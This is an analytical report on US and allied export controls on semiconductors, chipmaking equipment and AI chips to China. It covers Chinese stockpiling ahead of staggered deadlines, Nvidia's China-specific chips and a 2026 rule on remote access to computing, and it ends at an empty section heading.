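Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the ZTE ban. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In September 2015 China published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced manufacturing. Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the targets for chipmaking equipment. The sizes in nanometres (nm) refer to generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.

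| Target in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies supply 50 per cent of equipment for 90–32 nm chips | Before 2020 |
| Chinese companies supply 50 per cent of 90 nm lithography machines | Before 2020 |
| Chinese companies supply 30 per cent of equipment for 20–14 nm chips | Before 2025 |
| China makes immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines | Before 2025 |
| China makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind | Before 2030 |

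Chinese toolmakers had also received tax breaks, free land and grants for years before 2018, and the national chip fund bought a stake in one of them, AMEC, in 2015. Allen also cites the $1.3 billion in state support that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, received in 2021. That example is less convincing because the money came before the broad controls of October 2022 but three years after the ZTE ban, so some of it may have been a response to the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei.

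Allen also found that research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls began. This is good evidence that American controls do not explain all of the Chinese equipment industry's growth. It is weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, since growth might have slowed sooner without them.

Chinese chipmakers became more willing to buy Chinese tools around 2019, which the 2015 targets also do not explain. They had avoided these machines for years because an unreliable one could ruin production. One manager asked Nikkei who would previously have "bother[ed]" to try them. The threat of sanctions made the risk more acceptable, and toolmakers gained the chance to improve their machines in real factories. By 2021 Kingstone, which makes ion implanters, had no production capacity left for the year. Government money had supported the toolmakers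 but had not won them enough customers, and fear of American controls helped bring in more.

Allen accepts much of this. He cites YMTC himself and agrees that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies more eager to replace American technology. His main point is that they may want substitutes without being able to make them. YMTC's review found that high-end lenses, precision bearings, vacuum chambers and several other parts still had to come from abroad. By CSIS's count, Chinese firms supplied only 9.6 per cent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023. Bernstein Research estimated the share at about 15 per cent, up from about 10 per cent in 2021.

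The distinction also suggests a problem with the order in which Washington acted. Allen thinks the controls of 2018 to 2020 may have strengthened demand for Chinese equipment while leaving Chinese toolmakers free to obtain American parts and expert advice, most of which remained legal until October 2022. He presents this as one plausible reading of the data, and it fits YMTC's case well. YMTC was added to the Entity List in December 2022, more than three years after its review began, and for most of that time its Chinese suppliers could still learn from American ones.

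YMTC's preparation helped only partly. Soon after the listing, it reportedly planned to cut up to 10 per cent of its staff, and Allen judges that American controls set back Chinese flash memory production, at least for a time. By September 2024 Chinese suppliers were handling more of its main production steps, but it still relied on important machines from the Dutch company ASML and the American company Lam Research, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). In August 2026 it completed a regulatory step towards going public, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). The early review probably helped YMTC survive, though its stored parts and state backing must also have helped.

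## Chipmaking equipment and memory: purchases ahead of the 2023 and 2024 controls

In October 2022 the United States moved from restricting individual companies, such as Huawei and Fujian Jinhua, to restricting advanced chipmaking throughout China. Over the next two years Chinese chipmakers bought foreign machines on a scale their suppliers had never seen, while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands added further controls one at a time.

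Five companies make an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The US House's bipartisan Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales figures from all five and found that China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Fear of further controls explains some of this increase. But China was also building many new factories, and the Dutch, Japanese and US rules differed in which machines they still allowed it to buy.

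### What the machines do and why they store well

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition tool adds a thin film of material, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool removes material from the areas the pattern leaves exposed. ASML dominates lithography. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron compete in deposition and etching, and KLA makes tools that inspect the results.

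The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government has kept these out of China, so Chinese chipmakers rely on the next best kind, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. With DUV machines, chipmakers can print finer details than one exposure allows by splitting the pattern across several exposures of the same layer. TSMC made 7 nm phone chips this way in 2018 and 2019, and SMIC later did the same.

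Repeated exposure causes more errors, which matter most for large chips such as AI processors. *All In*, an analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, gives an example in which a wafer holds either 600 phone processors or 66 of Nvidia's A100 AI processors. If 20 random defects each ruin one chip, the factory loses 3 per cent of the phone processors but 30 per cent of the AI processors.

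Stockpiled chipmaking machines lose value more slowly than stockpiled AI chips, because carmakers and other manufacturers keep buying older kinds of chips, and because old immersion lithography machines can still make fairly advanced chips. However, the machines need spare parts and skilled servicing for as long as they run.

### Staggered dates

| Date | Step | What Chinese buyers could still get |
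|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States announces controls on equipment for advanced chips | Most Dutch and Japanese machines |
| January 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands agree to add controls of their own | The same machines, until the new rules apply |
| 23 July 2023 | Japanese rules take effect | Dutch machines and less advanced Japanese ones |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch licensing takes effect | Advanced immersion machines until 1 January 2024, and older ones after that |
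| 17 October 2023 | BIS announces a wider rule, effective 17 November | Newly covered items for one more month |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS restricts advanced memory and more tools | Some newly covered items until 31 December |

The first controls reduced buying. Pan's *Tech war* reports that China imported 4,789 chipmaking machines in December 2022, 35.3 per cent fewer than a year earlier. News of the allied deal then increased buying. Two people in the supply chain told Pan in early 2023 that large Chinese firms were stockpiling, and one said some were "overbuying" beyond their current production plans. A Beijing equipment maker had filled several large warehouses with materials and components, including some that American controls did not cover. Both sources were anonymous, and there was little customs data yet to check their claims against.

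Later data fit their account. Hayakawa found that Dutch equipment exports to China rose steeply from May 2023. China's total equipment imports that October were nearly 80 per cent higher than a year earlier. Bonnet and colleagues found that imports nearly doubled in the year to December 2023, the last month of the Dutch grace period.

The increase looks larger than it was because imports were so weak at the end of 2022. If their value fell by 35 per cent in December 2022, as the number of machines did, then doubling a year later would put it only about 30 per cent above its December 2021 level. The timing still suggests that buyers were ordering ahead of the controls. Machines take six months to a year to arrive, so buyers had ordered most of the December 2023 deliveries between December 2022 and June 2023. The allies reached their deal during that period, and the Dutch government announced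 its rules at the end of it.

Bonnet and colleagues estimate that equipment exports to China from economies other than the United States rose by 28 per cent after the October 2022 controls and by 74 per cent after those of November 2023. But their data end in August 2024, and given the same delay between order and delivery, most machines that arrived before mid-May of that year must have been ordered before the November rule took effect. Much of the 74 per cent rise was therefore a response to earlier events or to the expectation of new controls.

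Judging by prices, Chinese buyers wanted the best machines first. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024. ASML's average price worldwide, excluding EUV machines, rose by only about 20 per cent. Most of the difference must have come from Chinese buyers choosing more advanced models. This shift peaked in the second half of 2023, just before the Dutch deadline, and levelled off in 2024.

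### After the Dutch deadline

Chinese imports stayed high through the first half of 2024, so a rush to beat the Dutch deadline cannot explain all of the buying. China bought 26 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024.

A difference between the Dutch and American rules helps explain this. The Dutch rule covered ASML's immersion machines from the NXT:2000i upwards. The American rule also covered two older models, including the NXT:1980i, but only for factories making advanced chips, so other Chinese factories could still buy the NXT:1980i freely. The House committee found that Chinese orders for two of the newly restricted models fell to zero, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. It warned that companies such as SMIC can use this machine to make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently.

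Buyers may also have placed these orders early because Washington had said it would update its controls every year and the NXT:1980i was an obvious next target. But a factory that needed an immersion machine for ordinary chips would have ordered the same model, so the orders alone don't show which motive was stronger.

### Growth in sales by non-American firms

The House committee also measured sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time of sale. These sales were usually legal, and ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly did not need American licences for them. Between 2022 and 2024 the two companies' revenue from listed customers more than tripled. In 2024 ASML sold listed customers $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The three American companies together sold them $786 million, 56 per cent less than in 2022.

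The American companies therefore lost about $1 billion a year in sales to listed customers, while the foreign companies gained nearly $3 billion. This is a clear case of self-handicapping, because the rule reduced American suppliers' sales without stopping the target from buying similar equipment. But no American company competes with ASML in its main business, so ASML was not replacing American machines. Tokyo Electron is the better example because it sells many of the same types of tool as Applied Materials and Lam.

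Also, most of the boom came from sales to companies that Washington had not yet listed. The five toolmakers' total sales to China grew by about $15 billion, five times the foreign companies' gain from listed customers.

Some of these customers were added to a restriction list soon afterwards. For four of the five toolmakers, companies listed by February 2025 had provided 45 per cent of all Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. Lam's sales to customers already listed fell by about $900 million between its 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, while its sales to all the companies that would be listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee thinks newer companies were filling in for restricted ones, and several of the newer companies had ties to Huawei. It does not accuse Lam of breaking the law.

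These figures are limited evidence of an announcement effect. A company may buy heavily because it expects BIS to list it, but BIS may also list a company because it has bought so much. The figures also follow each toolmaker's fiscal year, and four of the five had closed their 2024 accounts before the December controls, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether sales jumped in the last weeks before a rule.

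### Stockpile or ordinary expansion?

The sellers' own statements are the best evidence that buyers ordered more than they could use. CSIS reports that in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon. Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they had already bought. In August a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. CSIS concludes that many machines had probably not yet been installed.

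Executives have reasons to choose their words carefully on such calls, but here they were warning investors about weaker sales, which companies rarely do without cause. But toolmakers have generally attributed the boom to China building factories for older kinds of chips. Rhodium Group expected China to add more of this capacity over the next few years than the rest of the world combined.

The Chinese memory maker CXMT expanded its capacity from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a DigiTimes report that CSIS cites. CXMT was using the added equipment to make chips, which is more useful than storing it, so this was not a stockpile in the usual sense. But CXMT may have built its factories sooner because it feared losing access to the equipment. Building early for that reason can be an announcement effect, just as stockpiling can.

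Weaker demand elsewhere may also have contributed. Bonnet and colleagues found that American and European equipment exports to the rest of the world began to fall in the second half of 2022. Toolmakers with fewer orders from other customers could have served Chinese buyers faster, even if those buyers had not feared controls.

The effect of gaps between national rules is hard to measure from export data. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the controls raised equipment exports to China by 139 per cent from the European Union, 94 per cent from Singapore and 65 per cent from Japan, with no significant change in exports from the United States. These estimates don't show how far Chinese buyers switched to foreign suppliers, because American toolmakers' sales to China also grew quickly as they shipped more machines from factories abroad. CSIS estimates that their sales to China were 1.6 times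 American equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. KLA and Applied Materials have factories in Singapore, so some of Singapore's increase probably came from American companies.

Industry sources told CSIS that companies had originally moved production to avoid controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. As a result, the country lost manufacturing work while China still received the machines. BIS closed much of this gap in December 2024 by extending its jurisdiction over equipment made abroad.

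No source breaks down the $15 billion increase into stockpiling, new factories and gaps in the rules, and the three overlap too much to separate precisely. For example, a chipmaker could buy an unrestricted Dutch machine for a new factory and order it early because it feared the next rule. Even so, the executives' statements, the prices and the timing make it likely that fear of controls led chipmakers to make a substantial part of these purchases earlier.

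### The memory controls of December 2024

BIS's next large package of export controls covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM chips sit in stacks beside the AI processor and supply it with data quickly. With slower memory, the processor would be idle much of the time. One analyst estimates that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produced almost all of it.

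Chinese companies had most of 2024 to prepare. Asia Times, relaying a Reuters report, said they began stockpiling Samsung's HBM early that year and accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. In August, TrendForce's *Chinese Tech Giants Reportedly Stockpile Samsung’s HBM ahead of Potential U.S. Restrictions* (2024) noted that the restrictions might come by the end of the month. BIS did not publish them until 2 December, and HBM suppliers had until 31 December to comply. Buyers who had hurried to beat an August deadline therefore had four more months to buy.

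All the reports of stockpiling come from three anonymous Reuters sources. Chinese demand for AI chips was also growing, so Samsung would have sold more memory to China even without the threat of controls. But most buyers wanted HBM2E, an older type that Huawei was using in its Ascend 910B processor and that no Chinese company could yet make. The new rule banned HBM2E and everything more advanced, so Chinese companies had good reason to stockpile HBM2E beforehand.

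Stockpiled HBM becomes outdated faster than a lithography machine because AI companies keep moving to newer types, but it can still support a year or two of production. The House committee cites one analysis that expected Huawei to make 800,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025 with stockpiled memory, then only about 300,000 in 2026 if Chinese HBM production remained a bottleneck. The US government's estimate for 2025 was no more than 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. Part of the supply assumed in the higher forecast may also have been obtained in violation of export controls, which would be evidence of weak enforcement as well as early buying.

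CSIS calls the delay between signaling new controls and putting them into effect "one of the greatest weaknesses" of American export controls. Washington updated its rules about once a year, while Chinese companies could place large orders within weeks. The delay gave BIS the time it needed to negotiate with allies and let suppliers keep selling in the meantime. But the memory ban would have constrained Huawei sooner if it had come before the leaks.

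The package also restricted more chipmaking tools, including some used to make HBM, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including nearly all of China's prominent toolmakers. CXMT was a surprising omission, as it was one of only two Chinese companies with a realistic chance of making advanced HBM. According to an unconfirmed DigiTimes report, the Japanese government had argued strongly against listing it. CXMT was also an important customer for foreign toolmakers, so leaving it out reduced the cost to American and allied companies, but it also gave CXMT more time to buy the machines it needed to make a substitute for the banned memory.

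China retaliated within a day of the announcement by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Its commerce ministry had spent the preceding months combining the country's export controls into a single list and writing rules modelled on American ones. The long notice may have helped China prepare its retaliation as well as build stockpiles, though it might have wanted the new export-control powers anyway.

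### Did the buying help Chinese toolmakers?

A surge of imports could hurt Chinese toolmakers by taking their customers. Their research spending grew quickly both before and after the 2022 controls, but its growth has been somewhat slower since 2021. CSIS suggests that competition from imports is one reason for the slowdown. Another possible reason is that the controls cut off American parts and expertise.

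Chinese toolmakers may have been slower to gain market share, but their sales kept growing. Rhodium Group found that sales at China's five largest publicly traded makers of wafer-processing tools grew at an annual rate of at least 30 per cent in each of the nine quarters up to late 2024. The market was expanding fast enough for both foreign and Chinese suppliers to grow.

Chinese suppliers gained share in 2025, after the import boom had eased. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites China Semiconductor Industry Association figures showing that domestic machines rose from 25 per cent of the equipment used in China in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the target of 30 per cent. Bernstein's *中国半导体设备* suggests that local companies could gain share faster after 2025 because early purchases from foreign suppliers have slowed.

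A rising market share can exaggerate Chinese toolmakers' progress. Suppose they sold $25 of equipment in 2024 for every $75 of imports. If their sales stayed the same but imports fell to $46, their share would rise from 25 to 35 per cent. If imports stayed at $75, their sales would have to grow by about 62 per cent to reach the same share. The real change probably included both higher domestic sales and lower imports. The association's figures are also hard to compare with the much lower estimates for 2023, which use different methods.

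The Chinese government also pushed chipmakers to buy locally. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) cites reports that a chipmaker must now buy at least half of its new equipment from Chinese suppliers to get approval to expand a factory. Such a rule would raise the domestic share even if foreign machines were better. It is partly a response to American controls, but it also serves the domestic production goals China set in 2015.

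Imported machines can help Chinese toolmakers more directly. Engineers can take them apart, and Chinese factories can run a new domestic tool alongside foreign ones that already work. Two of the companies that BIS listed in December 2024, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, have the same state owner as SiCarrier, a toolmaker that wants to replace foreign suppliers. The House committee expects the two companies to use their foreign machines to speed up SiCarrier's development. TrendForce (2026) cites a Reuters report that China has built a prototype EUV machine with parts from older ASML equipment. The government reportedly wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though 2030 is more realistic.

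Chinese toolmakers probably lost some orders in 2023 and 2024 because Chinese chipmakers bought imported machines ahead of the controls. Those machines later gave the toolmakers' engineers examples to study and kept Chinese factories running while domestic tools improved. The evidence for the lost orders is stronger because it comes from market data, whereas the evidence for learning comes mostly from individual reports.

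### Chinese production by late 2026

Domestic tools made up more than 40 per cent of the etching and thin-film deposition equipment in use in China in 2025. By the end of June 2026, AMEC had supplied more than 8,800 process chambers, the units in which its tools treat wafers, to over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

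China remains much weaker in lithography. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) finds that the country still depends on foreign suppliers for lithography equipment. In February 2026 the Chinese company SMEE was testing an immersion machine for 28 nm chips. It had missed the deadline in the 2015 roadmap, even though the controls had given it a strong incentive to move quickly.

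This weakness has limited the most advanced production. At the end of 2024, CSIS reported that SMIC was making 7 nm wafers in the low tens of thousands a month, although it had once expected to reach hundreds of thousands. Its stored machines kept production going but did not let it expand as planned. The import figures understate the controls' effect here, because a factory needs a complete set of tools and some of the most important ones were unavailable.

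### Another long notice interval

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would close many of the remaining gaps. It would restrict China's access to immersion DUV machines and to support for those it already owns. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) says the bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls. If they refused, Washington could extend its own controls to their equipment.

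China has known about the proposal for some time. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of such measures (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, IO+, 2026).

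Even if the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would last until the end of May 2027. By then, Chinese buyers would have had more than ten months since July, long enough to order and receive many machines. Any delay in Congress would give them longer. There is no clear sign of a rush yet. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, down from 36 per cent in 2024, although ASML's sales elsewhere have been growing.

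The Dutch government opposes the bill and says it should decide its own export policy. ASML has more to lose, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The company argues that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmakers, as 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. Chinese factories would have more reason to try domestic lithography machines if they could not buy Dutch ones, though ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument. The House committee replies that China already gives its toolmakers nearly as much money as they can use.

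The ban on support would make early buying less useful than it was in 2023. A chipmaker could still store machines and spare parts, but it would have to keep the equipment running without ASML's engineers. The ban would also affect the hundreds of immersion machines already in Chinese factories, including those making ordinary chips. The ban would therefore be a stronger control than another limit on new sales, and would give Beijing more reason to retaliate before it takes effect.

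## AI chips and remote computing: immediate rules, reversals and delays, 2022 to 2026

The United States has usually given less notice before restricting AI chips than before restricting chipmaking machines. Three times between 2022 and 2025, it told Nvidia, the main supplier, that a licence requirement applied immediately. Chinese companies could still prepare for later restrictions, because each one left them either a slightly weaker chip or another way to get the same computing power. They could often guess which of these Washington would restrict next.

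| Restriction | Official notice | Start date | Formal notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 chips | 26 August 2022, to Nvidia | The same day | None |
| Rule for all advanced AI chips | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | 14 days |
| Wider rule, including the A800 and H800 | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023, but 23 October for Nvidia | 31 days, cut to 6 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Mostly 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced it | About 4 months |
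| H20 chip | 9 April 2025, to Nvidia | The same day | None |
| Remote-access rule | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 3 days, plus 90 for existing data centres |

The dates of the notices to Nvidia come from its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

### The A800 and H800

The A100 and H100 were Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022. Under the October rule that year, a chip needed a licence only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The processing score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The data threshold mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

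The A100 scored 4,992 for processing performance and transferred data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS relied too heavily on transfer speed, since a manufacturer could understate that speed or sell chips with adjustable settings. BIS also underestimated how far developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

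The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. ChatGPT's success had raised demand everywhere, so some of these orders would have come anyway. Ordering early did not guarantee delivery, since only about $1 billion of the chips were due in 2023, with the rest due in 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-exchange threshold, so both chips now needed a licence. Six days after releasing the rule, the government told Nvidia that it applied to the company's data-centre chips immediately, probably to stop Nvidia from shipping as many as it could in the weeks before the rule was due to take effect. Nvidia told investors that the change would have no meaningful effect on its near-term results because worldwide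 demand was so strong.

Chinese companies had already had a year to buy the two chips, and they kept using them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The year BIS took to correct its threshold therefore probably helped Chinese developers more than the last 25 days would have.

### A rule that BIS never enforced

The Biden administration's last chip rule came with much longer notice. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a new control on the trained parameters of some advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect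 AI*. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026.

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its worldwide licensing section. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes Chinese companies using subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere to obtain advanced chips.

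On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the older requirement had applied all along. It also let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice. Bloomberg reported that officials disagreed privately about whether there had ever been a gap.

It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the year between the two announcements. If the number was large, China may have ended up with more computing power than it would have had without the Diffusion Rule.

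### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It calculated far more slowly than the H100 but had plenty of fast memory, so it ran already-trained models well. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Trump administration officials were considering restricting its sale to China. In April The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

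On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The same day, NPR reported that the White House had dropped the idea after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club. Anyone following the news could have concluded that the chip would not be restricted.

Nvidia's accounts roughly match the reported $16 billion of orders. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, a total of about $15.1 billion. These figures suggest that buyers had received less than a third of their orders when the ban began. Stockpiling explains only part of the orders, because DeepSeek's popularity that winter had made many Chinese companies want to run its models.

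The ban cost Nvidia much more than the shortened notice of 2023. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, because few customers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip. An immediate ban prevents a last-minute rush, but much of the cost of this one fell on an American company that had designed its product to satisfy the previous rule.

In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences after all. Officials issued some in August and said they expected 15 per cent of the revenue. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that governments once adjusted export controls only for security reasons, such as a change in an adversary's behaviour, and not as leverage in negotiations. Chinese buyers now had to consider that Washington might withdraw a licence if the next negotiation went badly.

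Beijing had also become less welcoming. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Sales did not recover after the ban ended, though it had lasted only about three months. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

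### Why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to case-by-case review in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad, required testing by an independent American laboratory and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

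That month Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to bring H200s into the country, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing then reportedly approved a first batch for a few large companies. In late February Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

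China was short of computing power when it turned down the H200, but the chip's quality made it a greater threat to Chinese chipmakers than the H20 had been. Huawei's chips could compete with the H20, whereas many developers would have preferred the H200 for training. Most AI developers also write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, so each large purchase would have made it harder to switch to Chinese chips later. Huawei needs customers to find faults in its chips and software, just as Chinese toolmakers needed customers to do before 2019.

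Washington had also given Beijing reasons to distrust the offer. It had banned the H20 and allowed it again within months, and it could ban the H200 after a company had built a data centre around it. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, a remark Beijing was unlikely to ignore because it already wanted self-sufficiency.

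Refusing the H200 was also less of a sacrifice than it looked, because Chinese companies could rent newer Nvidia chips in other countries, though they could not be sure this access would last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted that Washington was reopening H200 sales while Congress was growing more interested in restricting remote access, and called these "mixed signals".

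Beijing's need to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H200 implies that they did not yet prefer domestic chips. Substitution had created an industry that the government wanted to protect, although its products were not yet as good, and relaxing the American control threatened its sales. In 2022 China's AI chip industry was much smaller, so Beijing would have had less reason to turn away American chips. By 2026 reopening the market required the Chinese government's agreement as well as an American licence. Beijing's approval of some purchases suggests that it knew domestic supply was still too small.

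### What the remote-access rule requires

Garcia Herrero (2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*) found that Chinese companies dominate the market for rented computing power in South-East Asia. Renting was generally legal because BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

The rule of November 2026 gets around this by controlling the chips data centres buy. Suppliers anywhere need a licence if they know that advanced American chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers data centres serving companies outside China with a Chinese parent, and companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. A licence is also required if the data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

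Computing power counts as significant when the chips' combined processing score, calculated as in the earlier chip rules, exceeds 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

An operator might try to stay below the limit by spreading Chinese customers over several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Separate small sites would be poorly suited to training a large model, because the chips have to exchange so much data, but better suited to running a finished one, since each site can answer different users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than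 everyday use. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim, which is to make it harder for Chinese companies "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

The second main requirement is a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

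The 90-day grace period for data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit ends on 17 February 2027. Operators without a licence by then "face future export restrictions". This threat should work better on operators that want to buy Nvidia's next chips than on those that have all the chips they need. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

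### Did three days' notice mean surprise?

On 12 January 2026, ten months before the rule, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill restricting remote access. The Senate had not passed it, but the large House majority was a strong warning. On 31 August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that the government was considering limits of its own.

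The signals became more specific in early November. Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Huang then faced scrutiny over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. He resigned days before the rule. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), fear that the scandal would lead to new limits helped set off the rush for overseas capacity that Reuters reported on 12 November.

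The rule's general purpose was therefore no surprise, but companies could not have known its date, threshold or all the countries it would add. Morrison Foerster judged that the industry had expected some of the changes but not others. Chinese companies had at least ten months to make a general plan and perhaps two weeks to react to the more specific reports.

But advance notice helps customers who rent computing less than it helps buyers of memory or machines, because computing time can't be stored. A company can reserve capacity for years and still lose it in February if the operator fails to get a licence. It would gain more by training its next model early, since it keeps the model after losing access to the chips. The 90-day grace period gives existing customers another chance to do this.

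Moving to another region is a poor way to prepare for restrictions. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported on 6 November that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, was looking for computing capacity in Europe. Ten days later, BIS published a rule that covers data centres everywhere.

Rental prices don't show whether there was a rush. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index from the company Liquid Compute. A rush might have raised prices briefly in between, but the overall fall is more consistent with the loss of Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that Asian operators were trying to sell their capacity to Americans.

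Much of the rule's cost may fall on third countries. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Projects that depended on Chinese customers are now at risk. If American companies rent the spare capacity, Malaysia will lose less and the United States will gain computing power.

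### Are the controls now holding back Chinese developers?

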